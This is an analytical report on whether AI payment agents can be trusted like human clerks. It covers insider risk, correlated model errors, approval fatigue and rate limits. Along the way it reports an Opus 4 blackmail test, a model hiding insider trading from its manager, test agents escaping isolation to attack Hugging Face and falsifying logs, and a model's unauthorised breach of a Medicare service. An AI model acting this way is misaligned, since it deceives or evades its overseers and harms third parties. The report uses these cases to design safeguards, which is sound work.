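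Agents can also create risks together that none of them poses alone. The invoice firm's finance director accepted an agent that pays only listed suppliers, and estimated its risk on the assumption that getting onto the list was hard. The head of purchasing might separately accept another agent that reads application forms from new suppliers and adds them to the list. Each record looks reasonable by itself, but a fraudster could then email a form to one agent and an invoice to the other, and be paid without a person having to look at either.

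Anthropic learned of one such combination from its logs, after its incident-response agent had asked a second agent to write a fix. Clinton judged that the worst result would have been a line from a production log ending up in a proposed code change. The company has since made this kind of cooperation a regular practice. Its compliance teams also run agents, and Clinton concludes from their experience that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't keep up when systems change faster than people can document new risks. NIST's framework gives the job of looking across systems to a "risk executive function", which advises the officials who approve them. At a small firm, this could be one person who reads every acceptance record and checks which agents can affect each other.

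Companies have been removing human approval requirements quickly. In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Help Net Security, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Three-quarters had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. 84% said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

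These figures need some caution because Help Net Security doesn't say who paid for the survey, and the only expert it quotes is Nandakumara, whose company sells products that limit what systems can reach. The survey also doesn't show that removing approvals caused the problems, or how many of the removals followed a proper risk assessment. But the 49% figure suggests that about half of these organisations would struggle to state an agent's residual risk, since they couldn't check afterwards what it had done. According to Nandakumara, organisations often plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

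### Duties that a signature cannot remove

The law sometimes requires oversight even if the person who accepts the risk thinks the agent needs none. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, but it does rule out the sufficient version of the human-equivalence test for high-risk uses. A bank, for example, could not let an AI system assess borrowers without oversight just because its loan officers decide alone.

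The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the legal rules that apply to common types of agent. An agent that checks invoices and triggers payments falls under data-protection law if it handles personal data, but it becomes high-risk only if it deals with creditworthiness. So if the firm later let the agent decide which private customers may pay in instalments, its legal position could change even though its model and software stayed the same. A manager who only compares the agent with a clerk doesn't produce the full inventory that the paper advises providers to begin with, which covers the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

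The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published a standard for agentic AI in government, which doesn't bind private firms. It advises agencies to settle who has the right to make decisions and who is accountable, and to build defined decision points and approvals into an agent's work. It suggests keeping a "human on the loop", meaning the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. A government department that followed this advice could let an agent pay small invoices without prior approval, but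 someone would have to watch the agent, and it would have to produce logs that people can audit.

Nandakumara says that financial regulators expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI, both under the UK's senior managers regime and at the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). This is a vendor's summary, and the rules cover a firm's whole business, not just AI. Under the UK regime, banks and insurers assign areas of responsibility to individual senior managers. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can take action against her personally. In Australia, APRA and the securities regulator jointly run a similar regime for banks, insurers and pension funds.

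These regimes cover the invoice firm's bank but not the firm itself. If the bank deployed its own payment agent and the agent caused a breach, the responsible manager would have to explain what she had done to prevent it. An acceptance record with estimates, safeguards and a daily check would help her do that, but having written only "same as for a clerk" would not.

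## Safeguards on people that do not carry over to AI agents

A manager who writes "same as for a clerk" on an acceptance record assumes that whatever makes it safe to trust the clerk also makes it safe to trust the agent. The main objection to the sufficient version of the human-equivalence test is that this assumption is often false. As an argument, it runs:

1. It is acceptable to let the clerk pay invoices of up to $5,000 alone.
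2. It is acceptable partly because of safeguards outside the permission itself, such as her fear of losing her job.
3. The agent lacks some of these safeguards.
4. So the fact that the arrangement is acceptable for the clerk doesn't establish that it is acceptable for the agent.

The firm may still be right to grant the agent the permission, or even a broader one, but it needs some other reason for doing so.

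The claim about the clerk matters even more to the test's supporters than to its critics, because if she shouldn't be paying invoices alone, the test only copies the firm's mistake. According to *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, companies commonly give a new employee a copy of an existing set of permissions because that is simpler than working out the least access the employee needs. Suppose the clerk's account is a copy of her predecessor's, and he also ran the payroll. She can open the payroll screen, though she never has and nobody decided that she should be able to. An agent with the same permissions could open it too. The test should therefore start from what the firm has decided the clerk may do, which can be much less than her account allows.

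The clerk's permission probably depends on outside safeguards. The firm would be unlikely to let her pay $5,000 alone if it could never trace a payment to her, dismiss her or sue her. Infosecurity Magazine argues more generally that the designers of authorisation systems expected other things to restrain people, so they didn't try to block everything a user might attempt. The article gives no historical evidence for this, but the claim fits the invoice firm. The bank's software would let the clerk send $50,000, and she stops at $5,000 because she respects the firm's rule.

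Some permissions don't depend on such safeguards. The firm would let anyone read its public price list, so the objection is no reason to keep the list from the agent. For payments, it is hard to say how much each safeguard contributes. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security, the practice of managing risks from trusted staff, to AI. They admit that many established personnel security processes are based on little empirical evidence.

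### What restrains the clerk

A court can punish a clerk who steals, and a firm can dismiss one who is careless. Martin and Mercer point out that people can, at least in theory, be held accountable for what they do. It is unclear whether an AI system could be held accountable in any meaningful sense, and there is no agreement on who should be accountable in its place.

The firm may lose less than it seems by giving up the clerk's personal liability. A clerk who carelessly misdirects $20,000 probably can't repay it, so the firm or its insurer bears the loss whether a clerk or an agent made the payment. Her liability matters mainly because it deters deliberate fraud. An agent has no gambling debts to motivate fraud and, as Martin and Mercer remark, doesn't take out grievances on its manager. The firm can instead hold liable the people responsible for the agent, such as its named owner and the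 finance director who accepted the risk. They could lose their jobs, so they have a reason to keep checking on it.

Threatening the agent itself is unlikely to help. Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the Claude Opus 4 safety report on a test in which the model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had set up the situation to provoke this, but the prospect of removal did not deter the model.

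The clerk also knows many things about her job that nobody has told her. The firm has no rule against reading the managing director's expense claims when they turn up in the wrong folder, but she would probably close the file. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts this hesitation with an agent that exploits every permission it has to pursue its goals. An agent instead has its written instructions and whatever its model learned about workplaces during training.

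Telling an AI agent what management wants may not be enough. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model received an insider tip about a share and traded on it, although its instructions suggested that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid its reasons when it reported to its manager. They think most people would find it obvious that it is best to do what management says, but a language model may not.

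More recent evidence suggests that an agent can recognise a boundary and still cross it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' written reasoning with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some also questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this very rarely limited what they did.

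More detailed instructions would help only when an agent doesn't recognise a boundary. A payment tool that refuses to pay anyone outside the supplier list also protects the firm when the agent recognises the boundary and crosses it anyway. But somebody has to think of each limit in advance, which the firm never had to do for its human clerk.

Before hiring the clerk, the firm checked her identity, her work history and perhaps her criminal record. Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalents for an AI system but suggest some analogies. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a little like a CV. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, which would serve as a kind of criminal record. The firm can also vet an agent more thoroughly than it could vet a person, because it can test the agent on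 thousands of trial invoices, many of them forged, and no job applicant would sit through that many.

Vetting has limits with people too. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders (people who abuse an organisation's trust) became a danger only after they joined. The firm therefore also relies on the clerk's character staying roughly the same, and on her colleagues noticing if it changes.

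An organization has less reason to rely on an AI agent than on a person to refrain from harm. Anthropic tested 16 models in situations where they could reach their goals only by doing harm. *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the models "consistently chose harm over failure", although they preferred ethical means when these were available. It compares them to a previously trusted employee who suddenly begins to work against the company. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in a real deployment.

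Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, caution that misbehaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean a model will behave that way in deployment. Good behaviour in a test isn't conclusive either, because an agent that handles 1,000 ordinary invoices well may never have faced a situation in which following its instructions meant failing at its task. Its behaviour may also change when the developer updates the model, or when well-meaning staff keep editing its instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot".

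Fraudsters trick clerks as well as agents, for example with an urgent email that seems to come from the managing director. But the clerk may notice that the director never writes like that, or walk down the corridor and ask him. She also knows without thinking that she should process an invoice, not obey instructions written in it. An agent's model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text. Martin and Mercer report that models tuned to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate.

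A clerk who found a note from a stranger assigning her a new task would probably ask her manager first. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took on work from other agents that had no authority over them. METR reports that they may have taken the requests and assignments they received to be instructions. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. One researcher said that the agents' training included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. That could explain their behaviour, but METR did not investigate it.

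None of this shows how often the same trick would work on an agent and on a clerk. The firm could measure this by sending both the same fake invoices. In the meantime, the firm's best substitute for the clerk's suspicion is to limit what a deceived agent can do, for instance by having ordinary software compare the bank details on each invoice with those on file.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

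A trick that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on many others, because they all run on the same model. If the firm hired 20 clerks instead, a trick that fooled one might fail on the next, and somebody would probably mention the odd invoice to a colleague.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copies of a model tend to make mistakes together. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always make mistakes on the same questions.

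The researchers then calculated how many independent forecasters the group was equivalent to, using the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. For ten copies, this gives about 1.4. Adding more copies barely raises the result because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4 here. In the experiment, the figure stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for groups of five to 40 copies, and ten copies betting together were no more accurate than one copy answering alone.

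This matters if the firm wants one agent to approve another's payments. If two reviewers each miss one forged invoice in 20 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same forgery about one time in 400. When their errors are correlated, that chance rises to p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is one in 20 and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.70, it is about one in 28, so the second agent catches less than a third of the forgeries the first one misses. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when such reviewers agree, they may all be wrong in the same way.

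Using different models may help. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four families. At that level, about one forgery in 47 would get past both agents. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44.

But the models in that experiment were small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) also found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) developed a measure of overlap in models'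 mistakes to study the use of AI to supervise AI. According to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*, the study analysed more than 130 models and found that their errors became more alike as the models became more capable. So the firm may gain little by buying the second agent from another company.

The size of this problem depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that two models may succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones without influencing each other. The same is true of people. The clerk and her manager would both catch a clumsy forgery, and both might miss an excellent one, so one in 400 is probably too optimistic for them as well. Begin and colleagues didn't test people, and they used only questions with two possible answers. They acknowledge that drawing on common misconceptions for their questions may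 have inflated the correlation. Their results give the firm good reason not to count a copy as a second reviewer, but don't show how much better a second clerk would be.

### Copies that act together

Agents can also coordinate with each other, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

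Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They were looking for a way to trick the software that would score their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Nobody had told them to help each other, but many gave up some of their own chance of success to help the group.

METR counted 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

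A group of 533 employees would differ in temperament and in what they had to lose. Any one of them could report the others, although groups of people go along with wrongdoing too. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, so a flaw in the model's judgement was likely to affect almost all of them at once.

This was a cyber-security evaluation, so it is weak evidence about how agents behave in an accounts department. The agents had been assigned to break into software, though not the software they attacked. OpenAI hadn't intended to release the research model, and it had switched off the filters that would normally restrict hacking by the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's analysis is also limited because the transcripts were so long that its team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

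If the invoice firm runs several agents, it can't assume that one will object when another goes wrong. It should also count any channel the agents can use to reach each other as part of the permissions it has granted them.

### Choosing the comparator

The firm will reach different verdicts depending on which person it has in mind.

| Comparator | What the firm relies on | What follows for the invoice agent |
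|---|---|---|
| Intern | A supervisor who looks at every payment | It pays nothing alone. |
| Experienced employee | Years of observed conduct and knowledge of the business | It pays up to $5,000 alone. |
| Contractor | A written scope, a login that expires and a company the firm can sue | It pays listed suppliers up to an agreed total, if its vendor accepts liability. |
| Twenty identical employees who err together | Limits on the group as a whole | All copies share one daily limit, and none may approve another's payments. |

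Comparing an agent to an intern overlooks two risks, even though an intern seems like the cautious choice. An intern learns from a supervisor's corrections, while an agent may repeat the same mistake the next day unless someone changes its instructions. An intern is also only one person, so the comparison gives a firm no reason to consider a weakness that all its agents share.

A contractor is a better match for an agent in some ways. The firm doesn't expect a contractor to know its customs, so it writes down what the job includes, and it closes the contractor's login when the work ends. It could do the same for an agent. But the firm also relies on being able to recover its losses from the contractor's company, and it lacks that safeguard if the agent's vendor refuses to accept liability for bad payments.

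There is no established practice for the last comparator, because nobody has ever managed 20 employees who make identical mistakes. It is still useful because it helps the firm consider how much could go wrong in total in one night.

Nothing seems to determine which of these people the agent should be compared with. The agent's job title doesn't, because a vendor can call its product a "junior analyst" or a "senior accountant" without changing the software. Its abilities don't either, because they are too uneven to match any one person's.

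The firm could instead look for a person who lacks the same safeguards as the agent, but no single person does. The agent resembles a contractor in its ignorance of the firm's customs, an intern in its short record, and the identical employees in its errors. The firm could use the strictest comparator for each of these, but it would first have to list the safeguards and judge the agent on each one, which would leave little need for a comparator.

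### Agents as insiders

Specialists in insider risk also compare agents with staff, but to decide how to guard against an agent rather than how much to trust it. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust and acts in ways that could do harm. They say the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

Pistillo and colleagues apply this view to the US government. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They report that GenAI.mil, a US military platform for AI tools, has passed 1.3 million users, and that AI models now run on classified networks. In their analysis, insider risk has two parts, which are authorised access and actions that cause damage, intentionally or not. AI models can now meet both conditions, so Pistillo and colleagues call their insider risk "functionally indistinguishable"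 from that of human staff.

This is a reasonable claim about consequences. If a supplier's bank details leak, the harm is the same whether a clerk or an agent sent them. But the phrase could mislead a manager into thinking that the same safeguards work on both, and the memorandum gives reasons to doubt this. Most US rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models. According to the memorandum, this gap could make the risk from AI models higher than the risk from people. This argument supports watching an agent at least as closely as an employee, but it does not support the sufficient version of the test.

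Organisations generally protect themselves from outsiders with fixed software limits and from insiders with review by colleagues. AI agents may suit neither approach, because they may need an insider's broad access and, like outsiders, outnumber the people overseeing them.

Personnel measures that deal with conduct and access transfer best. A firm can test an agent before trusting it, monitor its activity, review its permissions and revoke them quickly. Martin and Mercer warn about "privilege creep", in which employees keep old access rights as they move between roles. They suggest that an agent could gain extra access by persuading a manager that it needs the access to do its work. Regular permission reviews can catch both problems. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the setting where a model will work, followed by continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions.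 They also want organisations to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from further access.

Measures that depend on a person's life and feelings transfer poorly to AI agents. A background check may reveal large debts or criminal friends, for which Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalents in AI systems. A manager can talk to a troubled employee before she does anything wrong, but an agent has no personal troubles to discuss. Researchers have given AI models personality tests, but the results are patchy and nobody yet knows how to interpret them. Deterrence transfers only if the firm redirects it. Martin and Mercer propose deterring outside attackers instead, by convincing them that any attempt to manipulate an agent would fail and become public.

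It is harder to say whether the safeguard of colleagues reporting suspicious behaviour carries over to AI agents. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from several vendors check each other's outputs, which they liken to using human colleagues as detectors. The evidence on correlated errors suggests these checkers will often miss the same things. They could still be useful for screening large numbers of payments, as long as a person or ordinary software also checks the most important ones.

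### Substitutes for the missing safeguards

A supporter of the test can accept all this and reply that the firm can build substitutes and use controls that it couldn't easily use on people. It can record every action an agent takes, and it can suspend an agent mid-task without a disciplinary hearing or the risk of wronging an innocent employee. It can also issue a new credential for each batch of invoices and have it expire an hour later, which would be far too inconvenient for the clerk.

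The Hugging Face incident shows both these advantages and their limits. METR's team could read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, a record that no investigator of a human conspiracy has. But about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had successfully falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

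Suspension likewise works only once somebody notices a problem, and a faster agent can do more before anyone reacts. The agents began their attack on 11 July, and Hugging Face reported cutting off their access on 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, but it reported that agents had compromised more of its systems in the meantime.

A substitute must also do the same job as the safeguard it replaces. A perfect log may make up for an agent not fearing dismissal, because the firm can find and correct the fault. But it can't make up for the loss of the clerk's suspicion of strangers, because the fraudster has the money by the time anyone reads the log. Infosecurity Magazine recommends linking an agent's digital identity to that of the person instructing it, so that the system can check the authority of both. This would help the firm identify who was responsible for a payment, but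 it would not stop an agent from obeying a forged invoice that arrived during authorised work.

The sufficient version therefore needs some conditions. If a person in the role may do something unsupervised, the agent may too, provided that:

- the firm has deliberately given the person this permission and would still do so today;
- each safeguard that makes the permission acceptable either works on the agent as well or has a substitute that limits the likely loss at least as much;
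- any limits apply to all copies of the agent together.

In this version, the human comparison gives the firm only a starting point and a list of safeguards to look for. The firm has to judge the substitutes for those safeguards separately, which might take five minutes for a calendar assistant that can only suggest meeting times.

The safeguards in the finance director's acceptance record replace some of what restrains the clerk, but the invoice agent needs more. The firm would also have to test the agent on forged invoices, both before it starts and after each change to the model or the instructions, and use ordinary software to compare bank details. With these safeguards, the firm might reasonably let the agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 alone, as the clerk does. But all copies of the agent would have to share a daily cap of $20,000, which the firm never needed to set for the clerk.

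## When agents act faster than people can supervise

One reason the firm never set a daily cap for its clerk is that she is slow. She enters about 40 payments a day, so a mistake she keeps repeating can affect only about that many before someone looks at the day's list. The firm probably never thought of her slowness as a safeguard, but it loses that safeguard when an agent takes over.

### Counting the mistakes before anyone intervenes

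The number of mistakes that happen before anyone steps in depends on three things:

*expected bad actions = actions per hour × error rate × hours until someone notices and stops the errors*

Suppose 1% of the clerk's payments contain a mistake, such as a wrong amount or a duplicate. Only about a tenth of these mistakes send money to the wrong supplier. The firm notices a mistake after two working days. The clerk works 16 hours in that time and makes five payments an hour, so the expected number of bad payments is 16 × 5 × 0.01, or 0.8.

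Now suppose a larger company uses an agent to pay invoices for thousands of businesses. The agent makes 4,000 payments an hour around the clock, with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the clerk's. This company also takes two days to notice a mistake. The expected number of bad payments in that time is 4,000 × 0.001 × 48, or 192.

| | Payments per hour | Error rate | Delay | Expected bad payments |
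|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 5 | 1% | 16 working hours | 0.8 |
| Agent | 4,000 | 0.1% | 48 hours | 192 |
| Agent, errors stopped sooner | 4,000 | 0.1% | 12 minutes | 0.8 |
| Agent, rate capped | About 17 | 0.1% | 48 hours | 0.8 |

To match the clerk's exposure, the company would have to stop errors within 12 minutes or limit the agent to 400 payments a day.

If the mistakes are unrelated, finding one doesn't prevent the next, and 192 is the average number of bad payments that nobody has noticed yet. If the mistakes all have the same cause, 192 is the number of bad payments the agent makes before somebody fixes the fault.

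### Total exposure and the rate per task

A supporter of the agent could object that comparing it with one clerk is unfair, because it makes 96,000 payments a day, the work of 2,400 clerks. At the clerk's error rate and with the same delay, those clerks would have 1,920 bad payments outstanding, ten times as many as the agent. If the company has to pay all these invoices, replacing the agent with people would increase the number of mistakes.

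This objection is a good one when mistakes are small, unrelated and easy to correct. Each supplier cares mainly about its own invoice, and the chance of a mistake on it falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Correcting 96 bad payments a day, at half an hour each, takes six full-time staff, which a business of that size can afford. In such cases the error rate per payment is the right measure, and the agent does better than the clerks.

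The total matters more when one fault causes many mistakes. Suppose 5% of invoices use a comma as the decimal point, and an update makes the agent misread them. It would make 9,600 bad payments in two days. A clerk with the same misunderstanding would make four in that time, and the other 2,399 clerks would probably not share it. Copies of one agent are likely to share it, so splitting the work among many copies doesn't prevent the bad payments.

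The total also matters when the company can't get the money back, or can't survive losing it. If bad payments average $400, 192 of them cost $76,800, while 9,600 cost $3.84 million. A company with $1 million in reserve could absorb the first loss, but the second would put it out of business even if its average error rate were low.

So an agent could easily pass the equal-results version of the human-equivalence test, which compares error rates, and still make 240 times as many bad payments as a clerk. The sufficient version doesn't account for speed. A $5,000 limit per payment gives both the same permission, but the clerk can make 40 payments a day and the agent 96,000.

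### Why approving everything does not work

Prior approval ensures that nothing happens until a person agrees, but people can approve only so much. Even if the company capped its agent at 400 payments a day, approving them at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Without the cap, every hour of the agent's work would need 200 hours of approvals. One person who tried to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is enough to compare two amounts but probably not to read a delivery note.

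People keep up by looking less carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve.

The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

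The decline suggests approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But fatigue can't explain why most testers missed the command even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without enough checking, may be part of the reason. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Even if careful employees caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

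Many users had already stopped checking each command. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off approval requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. Some of these rejections are presumably about taste rather than safety. Still, people seem to engage more when they see a whole piece of work than when they see one step. The invoice firm's head of accounts might do more good by reviewing a weekly list of suppliers and totals than by approving each payment.

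### What happened to code review

Software companies have long used a form of prior approval. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

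The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

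This didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but they caution that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the human review may not have been catching serious problems anyway.

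At the company, the number of reversals per developer rose 1.4 times while the number of pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. A smaller share of changes therefore needed undoing, but the total number to undo still rose.

Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and related projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat its work. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents came into use.

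AI review doesn't seem to have solved the volume problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that it has. Its interviews with developers suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too many pull requests.

### How long mistakes go unnoticed

If people can't approve every action an agent takes, the company depends on noticing mistakes quickly. Clinton, the Anthropic security executive, doubts that existing insider-risk programmes are fast enough, and cites a figure of 67 days, on average, to contain an incident. An agent that makes four bad payments an hour would make more than 6,400 in that time.

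The figure comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. The security company DTEX sponsored the study. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), the average was down from 86 days in 2023.

The study's figure for insider incidents is a poor estimate of how long an ordinary payment error would last. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* notes that every organisation in the study had suffered at least one material insider incident. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) explains that the study also counts outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. A duplicate payment is much easier to find than someone hiding what they do. But fraud committed through a hijacked agent could resemble these incidents more than it resembles a clerk's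 typing error.

ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports an even longer delay from another survey, by IBM, in which organisations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a data breach.

In one well-documented case, an agent's conduct went unnoticed for weeks. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI model broke into a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was supposed to use published statistics to answer a research question from OpenAI about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare service.

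OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach. The team found it only because an attack by other OpenAI agents in July had prompted a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

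Establishing what the model had done also took time. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

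In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

This was an experimental model in training, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case doesn't show how often a business's agent would do something similar. It does show that records are not enough if nobody reads them. OpenAI had kept enough information to reconstruct the incident, but it took a long time to notice because it didn't look until something else went wrong. Someone also has to tell the people who can act, and those people have to read the message, so a company that measures only how quickly its software raises an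 alarm will underestimate how long it takes to respond.

### A precedent from automated trading

Stock markets faced the problem of speed before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the failure happened.

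A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. A later change to the code meant this function could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading. It was supposed to fill 212 orders, but it made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

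An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

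The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account went over it. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. An enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately, but it might also have interrupted normal business at times, because the account held other positions.

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed pre-set financial limits or look wrong or duplicated. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

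Under the rule, people set limits in advance and software enforces them. A person doesn't have to approve every order, which would make fast trading impossible. People remain responsible for whether the limits work, since the broker must review its controls regularly and its chief executive must certify them every year. The certificate Knight's chief executive signed said only that the company had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. A manager who signs "same as for a clerk" makes a similar mistake, because the signature doesn't establish that any particular safeguard works.

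A company with a payment agent could copy much of this. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its system with those that came in. Ordinary software could compare the number and total value of outgoing payments with the invoices received, and block payments when they don't match. The limit also has to cover all accounts and all copies of the agent together. Knight had limits for some trading groups but didn't enforce one for the whole firm.

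The precedent is less helpful for agents that do other kinds of work. Software can compare the amount of a trade or payment with a limit, but an email that discloses a confidential contract has no such amount, and sending one can be worse than sending a thousand harmless emails. A company can still cap the number of emails these agents send, but it can't rely on the cap to prevent the worst outcome.

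### Remedies and what they miss

A company can reduce its risk by slowing the agent, limiting the damage it can do or noticing mistakes sooner. Each method has a drawback and leaves some mistakes uncaught.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | Less work done per hour | A single large mistake |
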